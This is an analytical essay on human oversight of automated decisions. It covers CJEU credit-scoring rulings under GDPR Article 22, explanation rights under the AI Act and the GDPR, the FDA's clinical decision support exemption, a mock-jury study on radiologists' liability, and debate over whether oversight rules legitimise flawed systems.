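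The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each output. Its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court saw a gap in this argument, because SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

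According to the National Law Review, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", even where people were involved. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

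The ruling sensibly considers how lenders use a score, not just whether an employee is present. But its test is how much they rely on the score, not whether they rely on it well. Suppose a score predicts repayment correctly for 90% of applicants. A loan officer who always follows it will be right 90% of the time, and the score will count as the decision. If she overrules it at random for 20% of applicants, she will rely on it less but be right only 74% of the time. The Court set no figure for how much disagreement is enough, and a lender shouldn't create disagreement for its own sake. It would do better to show that its staff have information the score doesn't reflect and that their overrides are usually right.

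Article 22 could also affect a hospital that lets a model clear mammograms without a radiologist. Clearing a scan probably has a significant effect on a woman who turns out to have cancer, and the decision would use health data. Article 22 allows such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in both cases. The hospital would need legal advice before it acted on the German estimate that leaving low-risk scans unread would more than halve the number of readings.

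### What the organisation has to explain

SCHUFA left open how much a company has to reveal about an automated decision, a question the CJEU took up in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. According to CJEU documents, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested very good credit, while its profiling had classed her as not creditworthy. It had also told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which didn't help her work out what had happened.

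An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The CJEU required something less technical, a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reported that if the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

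The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, anyone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right covers most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit and hiring, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. A woman whose radiologist used AI to read her mammogram would therefore usually have no claim under Article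 86. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent one, and a contribution on AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, says that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

An organisation can describe the AI's role honestly only if it knows what that role was. A loan officer who saw the score before she read the application can't say what she would have decided without it. If the software stored her judgement before showing her the score, the lender could tell the applicant whether the score had changed it.

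It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The amendment postponed only three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in another chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, and they don't apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027.

### The American test of independent review

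In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so a mammogram model remains a regulated device. A program that suggests drugs from a patient's record might qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

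The basis for a recommendation can mean the medical evidence behind it or the calculation that produced it. A doctor can check whether a guideline supports a drug for this patient, but she can't check a neural network's weights, and a language model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. Even checking the evidence is imperfect protection, as the dermatology experiment with linked sources showed.

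The American condition depends on what the maker intends, while the CJEU looked at what lenders do. Software could therefore meet the condition even if busy doctors accept nearly everything it recommends. A separate set of FDA transparency principles fits the evidence better because, as Strong and colleagues note, one of them focuses on the performance of the human–AI team.

### Liability for a missed bleed

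If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the radiologist was negligent. In a 2026 mock-jury experiment, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 11 to 33 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But a real jury that has heard expert witnesses may decide differently.

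The participants also knew that the bleed was real, whereas a radiologist knows only that the AI has flagged something she doesn't see. If most such flags are false alarms, she will usually be right to dismiss them. Suppose that 1,000 flags look wrong to radiologists and that 20 of them are real bleeds. If the hospital considers a missed bleed 20 times as bad as a needless follow-up scan, dismissing all the flags is as bad as 20 × 20 = 400 needless scans. Following them all would lead to 980 needless scans, so the hospital should want its radiologists to dismiss them.

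Radiologists, however, have a personal interest in agreeing with the flags. If all 20 patients sued and juries decided as the participants did, about 15 cases would end in a finding of breach after one reading and 11 after two. A needless scan rarely leads to a lawsuit. Radiologists who want to protect themselves will therefore agree even with flags they believe are wrong, exposing patients to radiation, worry and delay.

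Liability may instead give a radiologist less reason to search hard when the AI flags nothing, because if she misses a bleed, she can tell the jury that the AI missed it too. These are the scans where a second look could matter most.

A record of two readings seems to offer some legal protection, which gives radiologists a reason to accept software that stores their first judgement. But the same record would also show a patient's lawyer each time a radiologist abandoned a correct answer or rejected correct advice. A hospital that wants honest first judgements should take legal advice on who can see them.

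### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people can't reliably do what human oversight rules require, so the rules give false reassurance and make flawed systems look legitimate. When a system harms someone, its supplier and the agency that bought it can blame the official who approved the output. Johannes Walter of the ZEW economic research institute said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

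The mock-jury result partly supports Green's point about blame, because participants blamed the individual radiologist. But the radiologist had rejected good advice, while Green is mainly concerned with officials who accept bad advice, for which they can also be blamed.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. As *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises the proposal, an institution would have to justify and evaluate the system, and the decision to use it would need democratic review and approval. This places the duty on those who choose the system, who can test it on thousands of cases, whereas a radiologist sees one case at a time.

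There are also good reasons to keep oversight duties. Without a rule, a supplier could sell a system that staff can't overrule, and no review before launch can anticipate every unusual case, such as a patient with an old scar or a professor with a broken leg. People do catch errors, as the seven clinical studies showed. A person who wants to contest a decision also needs someone with the power to change it. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met, so it doesn't replace the need for a sound system.

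These replies are stronger against the claim that oversight is useless than against the claim that it legitimises bad systems. To test the second claim, researchers would need to find out whether agencies adopt worse systems when a rule lets them point to a human reviewer. Strong and colleagues found that studies of AI in healthcare often discuss accountability but rarely test it. Meanwhile, lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring organisations to show, before launch and at intervals afterwards, how many of the model's errors their reviewers catch and how much of its correct advice they reject. An agency with poor figures would then have to improve the system or stop using it, and couldn't simply blame the official who approved the decision.
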